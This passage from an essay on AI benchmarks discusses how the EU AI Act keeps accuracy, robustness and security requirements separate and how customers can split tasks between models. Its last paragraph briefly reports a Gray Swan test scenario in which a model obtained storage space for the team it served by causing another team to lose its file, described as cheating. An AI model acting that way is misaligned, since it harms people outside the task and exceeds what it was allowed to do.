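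The AI Act takes a similar approach to systems it classes as high-risk. According to Eriksson and colleagues, benchmarks should inform the Act's requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The requirements are separate, so a developer can't offset weak security with high accuracy, as it could in a weighted average.

AI customers can also split their work between systems. If they give the coding to A and the medical advice to C, they get a score of 90 on both, compared with B's 70 and 72, and they need no overall ranking. Education authorities could send a child to only one school, though a common school could put the same child in a fast class for mathematics and a slower one for English. The cost of a second supplier limits how far customers can split their work, as do tasks that need both abilities in the same conversation.

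Whichever method a customer uses, someone has to decide how much each quality matters, and that person may not bear the consequences. In Gray Swan's shared-storage scenario, the team that gave the model its task got the space it wanted, and the other team lost its file. A buyer who considered only their own interests would have little reason to prefer the model that cheats less.
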